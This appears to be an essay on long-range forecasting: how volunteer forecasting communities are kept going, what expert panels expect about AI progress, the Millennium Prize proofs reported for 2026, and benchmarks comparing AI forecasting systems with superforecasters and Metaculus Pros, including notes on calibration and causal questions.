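Tolerant groups also keep bad ideas. Matthews cites the Extropians, an online group of technology enthusiasts in the 1990s, as a case where this kind of speculation went badly wrong. Their openness produced poor forecasts, but it also kept an important question under discussion. *A double feature on the Extropians* links to a review of predictions that seven of them made in 1995. It also finds that by 1996 the group, whose members included Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, had already discussed much of what people now say about AI and human extinction.

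Admirers of a forecast also tend to remember the predictions it got right. Matthews praises Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which forecast $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026; the actual figure was heading for $650–700 billion. Commenters on *How did Leopold do*, a favourable review of the essay, pointed out that the review had neglected the race between the United States and China, which was central to Aschenbrenner's argument. The reviewers agreed and added a section. A second scorecard, *Situational Awareness* (2026), rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong and four as open or too early to grade. It also states in advance what evidence would change each verdict.

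Tolerating strange questions can be worthwhile even if most of them lead nowhere. Suppose a group spends a week on each of 100 odd questions, and two of the answers are worth 200 weeks of work each. The group gains 300 weeks overall. Doing this calculation for a real group requires a list of the questions that led nowhere, and few groups keep one. The Extropians' archived discussions would be a good place to start compiling such a list.

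### Keeping volunteers

Most of these habits depend on people who work for little or no money. Forecasting websites attract them with points, rankings, companionship and interesting questions, but interesting questions aren't always useful. A few years ago, a forecaster rated a random sample of 200 Metaculus questions by how likely they were to affect decisions, how well they suited forecasters and how many people the subject affected. Only ten got the top score, and most of the sample seemed unlikely to influence any decision directly. The ratings were one person's rough judgement, and the forecaster pointed out that lighter questions may still be worthwhile if they build a community that later answers harder ones.

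There is a little evidence that short-range forecasting can lead people to longer-range or more demanding work. Superforecasters earned their reputations mostly on short-range questions, yet they were reportedly much less likely than the experts to drop out of the Forecasting Research Institute's persuasion tournament, which included questions about the rest of the century. But they were a small, carefully selected group, and the institute offered prizes. Rethink Priorities has recruited researchers from among Metaculus forecasters, so the hobby can lead to more demanding work for at least a few people.

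Grading old predictions is much less fun than making new ones. Of the eighteen people who offered to help grade the predictions in Kurzweil's book, only nine did. According to *Assessing Kurzweil*, the organiser had planned for dropouts by giving each volunteer the 172 statements in a different random order. Someone who stopped after 20 had still graded a random sample, rather than the same opening pages as everyone else.

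No published study seems to follow ordinary volunteers from easy questions to hard ones. Metaculus could check its own records to see how many people who joined to answer a question about sport or elections were still forecasting two years later, and how many had tried a question due in ten years or more. It could also invite a random half of new members to work on a long-range question with an experienced forecaster, then compare how long the two halves stayed.

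## What fast AI progress and AI forecasters change

Two reasons for giving up on human long-range forecasting became stronger in 2026. People who expect AI to transform the world by 2030 are hard to keep interested in a question about 2060, and keeping them interested can seem pointless if an AI will answer the question for a few dollars.

### If the decisive years are close

Sarma and colleagues, writing for RAND, argue that yearly assessments of AI would be too slow. METR's latest measurements support them. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold in a year (2<sup>12/3.6</sup> ≈ 10). An official who reads a new assessment every January would, by December, be using a figure about a tenth of the current one.

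Forecasters also have limited time, and an AI researcher who spends a day forecasting 2060 can't spend it on next year's models. If AGI arrives around 2030, much of the reasoning behind today's forecasts for 2060 will be out of date, and AI may be able to make better forecasts. On this view, forecasters should track what AI can do now, decide in advance which results would call for a response, and leave distant questions for later.

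This argument is strongest if AI changes society soon after it becomes capable of doing so. Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who also works on the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, expects a delay. In the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he compares AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges. Driverless cars provided about 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. Mayland expects that share to roughly double every year, reaching 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. He thinks growth will be limited by the need to build the cars and satisfy regulators in one city after another. The median expert expected 7.3% in 2027.

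The panel's forecasts also imply that much of the change in office and factory work will come after 2030. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert expects AI to assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, about four times the 2025 level. Questions about jobs and wages in 2040 could therefore still be open long after AGI arrives.

Experts also disagree too much for anyone to plan around a single date. The leaders of the top AI companies predict human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, according to a summary by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), while the panel's median date for AGI is 2050. The panellists also disagree about what share of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040 will come from AI-discovered drugs, with the top quarter saying 50% and the bottom quarter 10%.

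Dropping distant questions could be a serious mistake, because nobody can fill in a missed survey round later. Suppose there is a 70% chance that AI changes society so much by 2035 that an old survey series becomes useless. Another round costing $100,000 is still worthwhile if it is worth more than about $333,000 in the remaining 30% of cases. A year of monthly expert surveys costing $870,000 would have to be worth $2.9 million in those cases.

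It makes sense to move most expert time to near-term monitoring, because failing to notice dangerous progress next year would probably do more harm than a gap in a survey. Keeping a few low-effort, long-running series going takes little away from that work.

### A distant question that came due early

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. In August and September 2025, FRI's panel, LEAP (2025), asked 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public how likely AI was to solve or substantially help solve one by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave about 20% by 2030, and the median expert gave 60% by 2040. For 2040, Wladawsky-Berger reports 81% from the top quarter of experts and 30% from the bottom quarter.

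In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year, according to Alexander. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow. Superforecasters then gave a 10% chance that another would be solved by the end of the year.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's Claude model had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

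The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann Hypothesis might come in 2050. In July, Metaculus forecasters still expected a proof in the 2040s, and just before the announcement they expected one in about 2035, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. He notes that many had not updated their numbers, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier. But a question that had seemed more than a decade away was settled in four months. We can measure the forecasting error only because people had kept making predictions about a distant question.

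The proof's implications for *calibration* are less clear. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they consider 5% likely happen about 5% of the time. Researchers need many forecasts to measure this. *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes a study of about a million resolved questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. Overall, the probabilities closely matched how often events happened, but with consistent errors in some important areas.

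One surprise isn't enough to test a forecaster's calibration. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 5% to each of 20 independent events, there is a 64% chance that at least one will happen, and people will probably talk about it more than about the rest.

A surprise is still evidence, though. Suppose there was a 20% chance beforehand that forecasters were badly underestimating AI, so that events they rated at 5% really had a 30% chance. After one of these events happens, the probability that they were underestimating AI becomes

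(0.2 × 0.30) / (0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 60%

The Riemann proof had been part of a 10% forecast. If it counted as a second independent surprise with a true chance of 30%, the figure would rise to 82%. The rise should be smaller, because the same improvement in AI mathematics lies behind both results. But superforecasters had already underestimated AI in the 2022 tournament, which is a reason to start above 20%.

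The experts' 60% forecast for 2040 looks better. An early solution is consistent with it, and if the question resolves as yes, the forecast will get a Brier score of 0.16. Experts who said 81% will then score 0.04, and those who said 30% will score 0.49. A single question can't show whether the more confident experts were skilled or lucky.

The panel's question has not resolved yet, because it follows the Clay Institute's rules, which require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. AI solved two of the problems in 2026, but neither proof can qualify before the autumn of 2028, so the forecast for 2027 will resolve as no.

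Mayland read these rules before answering and gave a 2% chance by 2027, which will give him a nearly perfect score of 0.0004. A panellist who correctly expected a solution in 2026 but overlooked the two-year wait might have said 50%, and would score 0.25. Mayland deserves credit for reading carefully, but his better score won't show that he understood AI better. He also gave 40% by 2030, about twice the panel's median, but even that question could resolve as no, since seven years passed between the publication of the only earlier solution, to the Poincaré conjecture, and the institute's decision to award the prize.

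Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) has different rules, which require an AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. In mid-2026, the median forecast from its 17 forecasters was December 2035. The Riemann proof may not count, because Alpöge guided part of the work.

Within a week of the proof, the market price on P versus NP, another Millennium problem, being settled before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low but calls the jump an overreaction.

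### How AI forecasters compare with people

FRI runs ForecastBench, a continuing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. According to *ForecastBench* (2024), earlier tests used questions whose answers became known after the AI's training data ended but before the test. FRI asks about events that haven't happened yet, so an AI can't have seen the answers.

Each round has 500 questions. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from regularly updated records such as share prices and conflict statistics. The other half are "market questions", which come from forecasting sites and prediction markets and more often require judgement about one-off events.

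In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several language models. It was the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

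If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would still produce, about 41% of the time, a gap at least as large as the one FRI found. FRI therefore found no reliable difference in accuracy, but it didn't show that the two are equally accurate.

The human scores were also two years old. Thirty-nine superforecasters had answered one set of questions in July 2024, and FRI uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI systems that answered different questions later. FRI acknowledges that this comparison gets less reliable with time and planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026.

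Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and barely updated their answers, although they usually do best in teams that keep revising their forecasts. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a financial interest in this argument, but its description of the test is accurate. *Not So Fast* also notes that forecasts by one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its instructions.

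*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates how well a forecaster would do by copying those prices. The table shows scores on market questions in August 2026. Higher scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 50.

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| FRI's plain language models, without the market price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
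| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than they would have by copying the market price. After Dominus corrected for the number of tests, none did significantly better, though the superforecasters and Cassi's system came closest.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants AI forecasts for 2060, because few questions that distant have a well-informed market price to start from. Where a price exists, traders' reluctance to tie up money may have distorted it, and an AI that relies on it will repeat the distortion. The plain models had no news to read, so specialised systems would probably lose less accuracy without a price than they did.

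Metaculus compares AI bots with ten of its Pro Forecasters on the same questions at the same time. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes how this worked in early 2026. Bots first competed on about 200 questions, and the ten best formed the bot team. Both teams then forecast 99 other questions, so no bot made the team through lucky answers to the questions used in the comparison. The Pros had three days for each question and could read one another's comments, while the bots had 90 minutes and could not see the Pros' forecasts.

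For yes-or-no questions, Metaculus used each team's median. If the bots gave the actual outcome a probability *b* and the Pros gave it *p*, the bots' score was

100 × ln(*b*/*p*)

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average scores for every season so far. A negative score means the Pros did better. The last column converts each average into the probability the bots would have given to an event that happened if the Pros had given it 70%.

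| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' forecast if Pros said 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

The Pros' lead of 0.26 points in the summer could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.935). Four of the ten Pros still ranked above every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

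Adding more bots made the team worse, and all 274 together scored −12.08 against the Pros. The best bots may also share many of the same mistakes. After the spring tournament, the ten highest-scoring outside bot makers who answered a survey all said they used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or a later version of GPT-5, so ten forecasts from these bots are worth less than ten independent ones.

Both comparisons show that AI has caught up with very good forecasters on short-range questions, and sooner than forecasters expected. In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench baseline by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Within five months, AI had matched the baseline, although the forecasts were about beating it and some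 superforecasters had warned that the test's design would favour AI.

### What cheap forecasts make affordable

Alexander asked a forecasting system made by FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system took five minutes and cost $8 to produce an estimate of 7%, with 212 sources cited. Hiring a team of superforecasters would have taken weeks and cost thousands of dollars. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but all three may have relied on the same evidence, and nobody can check the estimates until 2040.

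At $8 a forecast, repeating the question every month until 2040 would cost about $1,300. Regular updates would prevent the problem Metaculus had with the Riemann hypothesis, where old forecasts stayed in the average after the forecasters stopped paying attention.

Because AI forecasts are cheap, researchers can also ask how several events together would affect a distant outcome. In its project with worried and sceptical forecasters, FRI asked only about single events. Ten yes-or-no events have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations. Asking people about all of them would be impractical, but an AI could answer for about $8,200. Researchers could then see whether a second surprising event changes the forecast much after the first.

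The forecaster Robert de Neufville, who works with Preseen, thinks AI could make forecasts much more useful for decisions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he argues that people can rarely decide what to do from a single probability. They also need to know why something is likely and what would make it more or less so. He says an AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. A year earlier, he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

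AI can also take over some of the upkeep. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that writes and resolves questions automatically. Earlier systems depended on regular data such as weather reports and share prices. For *Hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster delegated much of the grading of ten predictions to two AI models in August 2026. Grading is the kind of work that half of the volunteers on the Kurzweil project never did. People would still need to check a sample of the verdicts, especially if the same model also made the forecasts.

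### Conditional and causal questions

AI systems may be worse at conditional questions, where cheap forecasting would be most valuable. About a year before Alexander's November 2026 article, FRI found that AI forecasters did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters at these questions and would improve gradually. FRI expected better measurements within a few months.

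Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead someone who wants to know what a decision would cause. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a breakthrough in fusion research. If it happens, governments have an 80% chance of doubling their funding, and fusion power has a 70% chance of arriving by 2045. Without the breakthrough, both chances are 10%. Suppose also that the extra funding makes no difference at all. The chance of fusion power if funding doubles is then

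(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 50%

The chance of the breakthrough is 13% if funding doesn't double, 37 percentage points lower than if it does. Doubling the budget would not raise the chance, because higher funding is a sign that the breakthrough has happened. A minister could easily mistake the gap for the effect of the extra money.

The forecaster can avoid this mistake by estimating the chance of fusion power separately with and without a breakthrough. It is 70% with a breakthrough, whatever the budget, and 10% without one. AI can easily split a question by many such factors, and at least one company already tries something like this. But the method works only if the forecaster thinks of the factors that matter, and Alexander knows of no studies of how well it works.

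In the real world, nobody can observe both what happened after a decision and what would have happened without it. FRI is therefore testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a clone of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can save a game, ask an AI how likely an outcome is, and replay the rest of the game many times to see how often it happens. They can also measure cause and effect by reloading the same save, changing only one thing, and replaying the game.

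Detecting smaller effects takes more replays. For an outcome with roughly even odds, 100 replays of each version would give a typical error of about 7 percentage points in the estimated difference between versions, and 10,000 of each would reduce it to 0.7 points.

Alexander accepts that the real world is harder to predict than Freeciv. He defends the experiment by arguing that accuracy may fall by a similar amount in both when forecasters move from ordinary questions to conditional and causal ones. This is plausible for familiar subjects but less convincing for transformative technology, because players can discover only the inventions that the game's programmers included.

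The Agency Fund's *Prediction Tournament* will test causal forecasts in the real world. Its pilot offers $500,000 for predicting the results of randomised trials in social science, and the first round is due to open in December 2026. These trials assign treatment at random, so a hidden cause like the fusion breakthrough can't explain a consistent difference between the groups. However, few such trials last for decades.

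### Forecasting AI itself, and the years beyond the tests

AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. In an example from Mowshowitz, Claude put the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a 40-day window at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. On later review, it identified its biggest mistake as not considering that someone might ask because the proof already existed.

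Some of the error may come from advice that usually works. In its standard instructions, Metaculus tells its own bots to give extra weight to the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". This was a sensible rule in the spring tournament, where 67% of yes-or-no questions resolved as no. It is much less suitable for a field where the length of tasks AI can complete grows tenfold in a year. Alexander notes that some experts don't think AI forecasts have a special problem, and a list of famous misses can't prove them wrong without a list of successes.

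Errors about AI can spread to forecasts on other subjects, because most technology forecasts for 2040 depend on a judgement about AI. FutureSearch's system gave the respiratory infections goal a 7% chance, on the grounds that it would be extraordinarily hard to reach "without transformative AI acceleration". Suppose there is a 50% chance of such an acceleration before 2040, and it would raise the chance of success from 7% to 30%. The overall forecast should then be 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 7% = 18.5%.

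There is no direct evidence of how accurate AI forecasters are ten years ahead. Superforecasters answered their ForecastBench questions in July 2024, so comparisons between them and AI forecasters can't yet cover more than about two and a half years. The questions in Metaculus' spring tournament all resolved within five months. By the time a forecast for 2040 comes due, developers will have repeatedly replaced the system that made it, so its score will be of little use in judging the system people are using then.

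Researchers can't test today's AI systems on old forecasting questions, because the systems' training data includes the outcomes. They could train a model only on texts from before 1997 and ask it the questions about nuclear weapons and borders that Tetlock asked that year. It would have much less training data than a modern model and would probably be a weaker forecaster, but researchers could score its 25-year forecasts the same day.
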